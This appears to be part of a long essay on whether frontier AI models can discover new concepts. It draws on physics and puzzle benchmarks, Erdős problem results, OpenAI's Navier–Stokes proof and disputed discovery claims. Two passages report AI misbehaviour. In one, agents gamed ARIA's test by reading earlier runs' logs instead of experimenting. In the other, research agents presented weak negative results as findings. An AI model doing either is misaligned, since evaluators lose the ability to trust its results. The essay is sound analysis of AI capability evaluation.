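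Leakage gets harder to control at that scale, as Luo and colleagues also expect. If 0.01% of a trillion tokens came from after the cut-off, that would be 100 million tokens, or about a thousand books. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's grammar experiment, replacing 0.01% of a much smaller corpus fixed a failure that a much larger amount of ordinary text had not fixed.

Corpus size alone can't make a model's success trustworthy, but developers can let others check it by releasing the corpus. Luo and colleagues have released theirs, so anyone can search it for the source of a suspicious answer. If a model with a 1904 cut-off explained why moving observers disagree about simultaneity, researchers could look for every document that discusses the idea, remove those written after the cut-off and retrain the model. Retraining at talkie's scale would take about 2 × 10²² operations for each serious suspicion.

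## Tests in artificial worlds with invented rules

Researchers can also test the strongest current models, unchanged, in a simulated world with invented rules. The model experiments in this world to discover the rules, which it cannot recall because no text describes them. The designers know the rules exactly, so they can mark its answer.

### Altered laws of physics

NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to equations. As *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each based on a familiar law that the designers changed while keeping its units consistent. Each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three sizes of the system around it. The model chooses its own experiments and must state the hidden equation.

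Suppose gravity in one such world follows F = km₁m₂/r^2.5. A model that relies on memory will give an exponent of 2. A model that experiments can measure the force at one distance and at twice that distance. If the force falls from 8 to 1.41, the exponent n satisfies 2ⁿ = 8/1.41, so n is about 2.5. Two measurements are enough if the model starts with a power law as its hypothesis and can isolate the two bodies from the rest of the system.

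*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) marks NewtonBench answers in two ways. A language model judges whether the submitted equation matches the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants. A program also compares predictions ŷᵢ with true values yᵢ on N = 5,000 inputs:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σ [log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1)]² ).

The two measures can give different results. An equation with unnecessary terms can predict well and still be the wrong law, much as the orbit transformer predicted positions without using the law of gravity. An equation can also have the right form but predict poorly because a constant is badly estimated.

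Other benchmarks use whole simulated scenes. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues built 22 worlds with altered laws of motion because ordinary physics tests make it hard to tell reasoning from recall. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) starts with a control scene that obeys ordinary physics, followed by fourteen scenes that each change one law. The control can expose a model that reports strange laws even where there are none.

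### Albert

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built a broader test. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system that investigates five virtual worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has three to six simulated instruments and about five hidden rules, which make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't enter future models' training data.

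Albert is a harness in which a language model plays several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one to test, and a Technician carries it out. If the log grows too long, a Chronicler condenses it. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory, which it must do within 24 hours.

| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
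|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in any | No more than 3 of 5 in any |

GPT-5.5 found five chemistry rules. If these rules are as unfamiliar as ARIA reports, GPT-5.5 could not have recalled them. Gemini missed three of the five, and their absence from its training data would not explain why, since GPT-5.5's data would have lacked them too. Each of the last three worlds had some rules that no model ARIA tested could find.

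ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model that finds all the rules in only one run out of three, on average, would still get a perfect score about 70% of the time. Counting the best run can also understate what a model can find. Three runs that each find three rules may together find all five, but the score would still be three.

ARIA does not penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five right rules and twenty wrong ones scores the same as one with only the five right ones. A model could even gain by listing a rule and its opposite. There is no partial credit, so a nearly right rule scores the same as a missing one. Gemini and GPT models counted the correct rules and have agreed on every run so far. People have checked many of the results.

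The scores also do not show where an investigation went wrong. Albert may never have run the experiment that would reveal a rule, or it may have had the result in its log without thinking of the rule. Better exploration would fix the first problem but not the second. Albert logs every interaction, so ARIA could check the log for that result. If the result was missing, ARIA could supply it to a new run and see whether the model then finds the rule.

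Secret rules can still leak. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so ARIA now isolates each run.

ARIA also tested how much the harness matters. It asked Albert to find a good material among mixtures of 40 compounds, with a cost for each experiment, and ran each version of the harness 50 times with each of four models. Letting Albert write code or remember useful strategies from earlier runs brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. On another benchmark, though, changing the harness made a very large difference.

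### ARC-AGI-3

GPT-5.5, the model that found all five chemistry rules, scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press at most five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the mechanics, which later levels combine.

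*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, defines the score for a level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many earns 4%, and the foundation stops a run at about that point. A model could therefore complete every level and score only 4% overall. The foundation gives later levels more weight and caps each game's score according to the levels completed.

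To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions. It used a game only if at least two of them finished it, and set h near the median number of actions among those who completed the level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

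The best scores rose quickly on the games the foundation uses to rank commercial models. All four results in this table come from the foundation's own minimal harness.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

### One model, two scores

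ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a second result for Astra, a score of 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system for managing context, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations. The foundation tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons.

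| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort than with the Standard harness at the highest. The Provider Adapter did not add facts about the games or change the model's weights. Astra's failures with the Standard harness came from the conditions of the test, as the search explanation predicts. They therefore do not show that it lacked the necessary knowledge or that its architecture could not represent the rules.

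OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from past moves and short notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single screen takes 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the model could see at most the last 42 or so screens. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. A harness that made the 1904 model start afresh after every paragraph would likewise keep it from producing any theory that takes it many pages to develop.

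Training may still have contributed to Astra's lower score. OpenAI writes that its models learn with their earlier reasoning available, so they may have had little practice at choosing which notes to keep. A model with the same architecture and more of that practice might do well in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions and expects a future artificial general intelligence to cope with it.

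A harness can also contribute part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its past moves with Python code. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that models could read the screen and use the controls, but depended on strategies that people had designed. The Provider Adapter is a fairer test of the model because it relies on features that the developer also offers for other work.

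### Did the model find the rules?

A program can solve many levels without inferring the rules. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that requires no training. It keeps a map of the screens it has reached and systematically tries the actions it has not yet taken. On an early version of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

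Astra was much more efficient. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Blind search would rarely need so few. Astra also recorded the games' mechanics in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. This suggests that it usually worked out how a game operated and then planned a solution.

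It is less clear how Astra and other recent models acquired this ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from similar games, though he cannot tell what data Anthropic used.

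The evidence is stronger that something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, earlier sets of still puzzles in which each number stands for a colour. The foundation found that Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the benchmark or say which number meant which colour. If the same happened with ARC-AGI-3, missing examples partly caused the failures of early 2026, and the later successes show less about how models cope with unfamiliar games.

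By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the list gives one score per model and its entry for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter. Some models on the list do well only on the still puzzles. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The model can often infer a rule from examples that someone else has chosen, but it seldom succeeds when it has to gather the evidence itself.

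In March, the best score was 0.50%, which someone might have read as a sign of a deeper limit. Opponents of that view can now cite scores near 100%, but comparing generations of models does not show what removed the obstacle. The two Astra results support a more precise conclusion because only the harness changed between them.

### Planets disguised as a circuit

The programmer and researcher Pavel Panchekha tried to prevent recall in a different way, by keeping a real law and hiding where it came from. His *Can LLMs accelerate science?* describes a simulation of two planets, similar to Earth and Mars, orbiting a star. He recorded where the star, the outer planet and a fixed reference star appeared in the inner planet's sky over 30 years, in about 15,000 observations. He then removed the labels, told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked for the simple,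 almost geometrical model behind them. He hoped it would answer with Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses.

The model guessed that the numbers were polar coordinates and noticed that one signal repeated every 2.1 years. At first it described the motions with combinations of circles, as ancient astronomers did. Later it tried the sum of two circular motions, which corresponds to both planets circling the star. It never replaced those circles with ellipses, and after 67 minutes it submitted a vague description of a rotating ray and a "breathing" orbit.

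This is difficult partly because the ellipses are almost circles. The ratio of an ellipse's short axis to its long axis is √(1 − e²), where e measures how elongated it is. For Mars, e is about 0.09, so the short axis is only 0.4% shorter than the long one. Panchekha made the measurements about ten times more accurate than the ones Kepler used, so they were precise enough to reveal this difference.

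The model had the concept of an ellipse, because its report correctly described the reference star's apparent path as one. When Panchekha told it that the answer was a spherical transformation of the sum of two ellipses, it worked for another 41 minutes and concluded that the claim was well supported, though it could not fully reconstruct the data. It had failed to come up with the idea of using ellipses for the planets on its own. It might have done so with more attempts, but Panchekha reports only one.

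He acknowledges that hiding that the measurements were spherical may have made the task too hard. The story about circuits also pointed the model away from the most useful comparison. Kepler, by contrast, knew he was studying planets and had Copernicus's theory that they go around the Sun. As with any hint, the model's agreement with the right answer would be stronger evidence if it had also rejected a wrong one.

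### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar rules

Most invented rules do not need a new concept. In the altered law of gravity, force, mass, distance and exponents are all familiar, and only the number 2.5 is unexpected. By design, the games in ARC-AGI-3 use only ideas that people share from an early age, such as objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the fact that some things pursue goals, and each game combines these ideas in a new way. Success in these tests shows that a model can learn new facts by experiment and sometimes generalise by more than one step, but not that it can make a conceptual leap.

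Discovering a rule that contradicts a familiar assumption is closer to a conceptual leap. Suppose that in one world a moving object slows down whenever nobody is observing it. A model that discovers this has given up an assumption found throughout its training data. But a puzzle game gives a model reason to expect strange rules, which the 1904 model lacks because its task is to explain the real world. To make the two cases more alike, examiners could present the altered world as an ordinary laboratory and mix it with many worlds that really are ordinary.

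ARIA doubts the common criticism that models cannot invent new categories or hypotheses that go "against the canon", and has asked for experiments that could settle the matter. Such an experiment is hard to design because any rule in a simulation is computer code and can therefore be defined in familiar terms. Relative simultaneity could also have been defined in familiar terms in 1900. A fair test can therefore require a concept that nobody has named and that simplifies a complicated set of facts, but not one that is impossible to define in old words.

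### A world that needs a new concept

Suppose a world contains 50 substances, and pouring one into another produces a colour. Each substance belongs to one of seven hidden kinds, and the colour depends only on the two kinds involved, though at first the colours seem to follow no pattern. Listing the result of every possible experiment takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 entries. A theory that uses the kinds needs only 50 labels and a table of 7 × 7 = 49 colours, or 99 entries. A computer assigns the kinds and colours at random, so no text describes them, and even the designers have no names for the kinds.

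The examiner lets the model run some of the experiments and then introduces a new substance. The model may pour it into seven of the others and must predict the colours it will produce with the remaining 43. If the model has worked out the kinds, it can choose one substance of each kind, use the results to identify the new substance's kind, and predict the remaining colours, as long as no two kinds behave identically. A model that has only memorised pairs will have to guess. If a model also reports seven kinds in a control world that has no hidden kinds, it is finding patterns that do not exist.

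A sceptic could reply that sorting things into groups is itself a familiar idea. The small transformers that Chang and colleagues trained on random tables already learned to treat inputs with the same effects as interchangeable. A harder world would make the usual kind of theory impossible. For example, a balance could show that A is heavier than B, B is heavier than C, and C is heavier than A. No set of weights fits these results, because it would have to satisfy

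w_A > w_B > w_C > w_A.

A model that keeps assigning each object a weight will attribute the results to a faulty balance or hidden forces, much as Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that bodies contract as they move through it. To succeed, it has to treat "heavier" as a relation between two objects that does not place all objects in a single order. This example is too easy, since every model's training data includes rock, paper, scissors, which has the same structure. But a computer could generate many less familiar structures, and the test's designers could discard any that resemble a known one.

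Success in such a world would be good evidence that a model can form a concept its training data do not contain. The task would still be easier than much of science, because the designer guarantees that a short theory exists and that the model can find it with the available instruments. A physicist in 1904 had no such guarantee and could reasonably suspect that the trouble lay in an unknown property of the electron.

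## New mathematical and scientific results from frontier models

Whoever poses an open problem in mathematics or science doesn't know the solution, and no text contains it. A model that solves one has gone beyond its training data in some way, though not necessarily by a conceptual leap.

To refute Gangloff's conjecture about recombination, a result would have to be correct, be new to the model, and contain a new idea. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the best AI results in mathematics an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. This is a weaker claim than saying the results contain new ideas, because a significant result can come from known ones.

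Outsiders can infer much less about why a model failed because they don't know what text it was trained on or how many attempts it made. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and how much human guidance the model received. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, drew the same criticism. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

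### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a benchmark that avoids most of these faults. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

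Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
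| 548: trees inside graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300. The model had the same weights and training data as in the benchmark run, so its failure to solve these three within the budget fits the search explanation and can't be explained by missing data or the architecture.

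The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so solving three more problems through extra search cost about $200,000. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 remaining problems, about three for each, and solved none. Three failures on a problem are still compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt. Too little search could therefore still explain the failure on any one of these problems, although the 172 failures together suggest an average success rate below about 2%.

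A model can also fail the benchmark after finding a correct argument, if it fails to translate the argument into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture of Erdős, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep theorem that the prose version could cite.

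By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them by a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. Astra had failed on 12 of the 17 less than two months earlier, so those failures were not evidence of a limit on language models in general. But OpenAI has not disclosed how the newer model differs from Astra, so its success does not show what Astra lacked.

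### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of a fluid of constant density, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can.

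International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that can act and exchange messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens during the search. If a page holds about 800 tokens, they wrote roughly a million tokens for every one in the final 166-page manuscript.

Another model translated the proof into Lean, and the Lean version passed the computer check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) recounts that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but anyone who wants to know what idea solved the problem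 has to decide which proof to read.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most of these results therefore did not need a search as large as the Navier–Stokes effort.

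*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

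The 372 families cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. It also disclosed the prompts for only ten. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post that collects reactions, reports that the prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". This may have helped, because most text about open problems describes failed attempts, and a model trained on it may give up too early. If so, some earlier failures on open problems came from a learned bias that one sentence in the prompt could correct.

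OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and published proofs for two of them. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of physicists is convinced it is correct.

### A proof short enough to follow

Most of these proofs are too long or too technical for a general reader to judge, but Astra's solution to problem 548 is an exception. A graph is a set of points, with edges joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops, such as a chain or a star. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that if a graph with n points has more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, where k is at most n, then it contains every tree with k points.

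For example, suppose that twelve people form three groups of four, and that each person is friends with everyone in their own group and nobody outside it. There are 18 friendships, which equals (k − 2)n/2 for n = 12 and k = 5, but no five people are connected. The conjecture implies that any pattern of 19 friendships among twelve people contains every tree with five points.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Arrange the n points in a line in every possible order, which gives n! line-ups. In each one, mark every point that shares an edge with the first point. A point with d edges comes first in (n − 1)! line-ups and produces d marks each time. Every edge has two ends, so if the graph has m edges, the total number of marks is

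2m(n − 1)!.

For the second count, choose a tree with k points and call one of its points the root. A mark at position j succeeds if the first j points of the line-up contain a copy of the tree with its root at the front of the line. Let C be the number of successful marks. The proof shows that, on average, at most k − 2 marks per line-up fail, so

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C + (k − 2)n!.

If the graph contains no copy of the tree, then C = 0. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than this must therefore contain the tree.

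We still have to show that so few marks fail. The proof is short for a chain whose root is one of its ends. A chain of two points is a single edge, so every mark succeeds. Now suppose that the claim holds for chains of k − 1 points. Take a marked point at position j, and suppose that the points before it already contain a chain of k − 1 points that starts at the front. Swap the marked point with the first one. The new first point shares an edge with the old one, so together with the old chain it forms a chain of k points. Repeating the swap restores the original line-up, so different marks lead to different successes. The argument misses only marks at which the shorter chain first appears, and each line-up has at most one of these. Each extra point in the chain therefore adds at most one failure per line-up, so a chain of k points has at most k − 2 failures per line-up. The full proof extends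 the induction to every tree.

Double counting, induction and swapping two items in a list are all textbook methods. The proof introduces no new definition, and a good student could check the part above in an afternoon. It is not a conceptual leap by the definition in the opening section. Yet mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than sixty years and proved only special cases. They already knew every method the proof needs, so their failure fits the search explanation too. They had not found the right quantity to count, and Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

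### What mathematicians say about the ideas

Opinions on the other results vary, partly because few people have understood the proofs. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans". Neither doubts that the proof is correct. Until someone rewrites it readably, nobody can say whether it contains a new concept.

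Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the one about distances in the plane, and calls their solution a watershed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a colleague of the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman on the "ingenious ideas" in that work. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly.

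Much of the praise concerns importance, not novelty. One October manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who proved this would immediately win a Fields Medal. He was judging the result's importance and difficulty, but a hard problem can have a solution made of familiar parts, as the Erdős–Sós proof shows.

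Leech and colleagues count counterexamples in only 78 of the 372 families, and most of the others are general proofs. This is some further evidence against Gangloff's view that current systems do best at finding objects of a specified kind, because if that were so, we would expect many counterexamples. But a general proof can also use only known methods.

Two of Astra's five solutions contradicted what Erdős expected. Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. Training had evidently left the model able to contradict an eminent mathematician. However, the benchmark asks for a proof or a disproof, so the unorthodox answer is already one of the options given to the model. Similarly, the 1904 model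 would have an easier task if someone asked it to prove or refute that all observers share one true time.

### Where the idea came from

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online briefing, GPT-5 had actually found ten existing papers. Finding them was useful, but it is no evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems itself.

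That dispute was easy to settle because the earlier papers were public, but one over an enzyme system has been harder to resolve. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) claims that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Nobody knows yet what the new system does.

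Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on this information. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

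The dispute is about both who deserves credit and whether Claude's training data or instructions contained the finding. Mestre's unpublished work matters for credit whether or not Claude learned of it. If neither the training data nor the instructions contained the finding, Claude found it on its own, even though a group in Copenhagen already knew of it. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published the training data or the exact prompts, but it could let an independent examiner search both for the Copenhagen group's sequences and terms. Even if the search found nothing, the discovery would be a weak example of a conceptual leap, because Claude recognised a known kind of pattern in a new place.

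The Navier–Stokes proof has a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had solved a related problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that other rumours concerned the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. Although a rumour that a solution is near contains no mathematics, it is still a hint, because a company can use it to decide which problem to assign to 10,000 agents. Physicists in 1904 had no such hint about absolute time.

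### Research without a proof checker

A model working in Lean can check at any time whether it has succeeded, but most research has no such check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents perform without one. They used the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, so that neither the web nor the training data could contain the findings. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

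The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality, scored at 3 and 2 out of 4, was not the main weakness. The agents proposed directions that closely resembled those of the human researchers, but discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The AI systems they asked to review drafts never recommended acceptance, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

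These agents had promising ideas but failed to recognise their value, which supports the view of Shalyt and colleagues that judgement is the main bottleneck. The simplest search explanation does not fit, because both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They might have done better with a harness that forced them to continue, or with training on records of how researchers abandon one approach and start another, which are rare in published text. A learning bias is also plausible, since much of a model's training rewards finishing tasks with a clear goal.

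Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems, so a single bad harness probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

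### Calling it recombination afterwards

Whenever a model solves a famous problem, someone can describe the solution as a recombination of known methods. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by thezvi, expects critics to dismiss the October results as "glorified contest puzzles". Critics who read the Erdős–Sós proof established that it does consist of known methods. Claims that a result is new should also rest on reading the proof.

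The label "recombination" is too broad. Every proof that Lean accepts is a chain of permitted steps from a few standard axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If that makes a proof a recombination, then every human proof is one too. Special relativity could also be called a recombination of Lorentz's equations and Poincaré's method of synchronizing clocks. If a critic applies the label to every success, the claim that models only recombine can't be refuted, and it no longer predicts what models will fail to do.

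Bloom tried to set a standard in advance by selecting 68 problems. He expected that a solution to any of them would, with high probability, contain important new ideas, though he warned that some might have surprisingly simple solutions. His list keeps critics from deciding after a success that the problem was obscure, but they could still call the solution unoriginal, and they would have grounds to do so for problem 548.

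A better criterion would cover the solution as well as the problem. Before any model tried a problem, specialists could write down which methods they thought might work and what they would count as a new idea. Referees could then apply that standard to solutions by people and models without knowing which were which. If most human solutions also failed to meet it, a model's failure would not be evidence of a defect specific to machines.

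First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. About thirty experts assessed the answers for novelty as well as correctness in a double-blind review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer received a passing grade. But the problems had short proofs, which may not have required new concepts.

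Fixing the criterion in advance would stop critics and enthusiasts from changing their standards after seeing the result, but new concepts would still be hard to recognise. Referees of Lorentz's 1895 paper would probably have missed the importance of local time, as Lorentz himself did.
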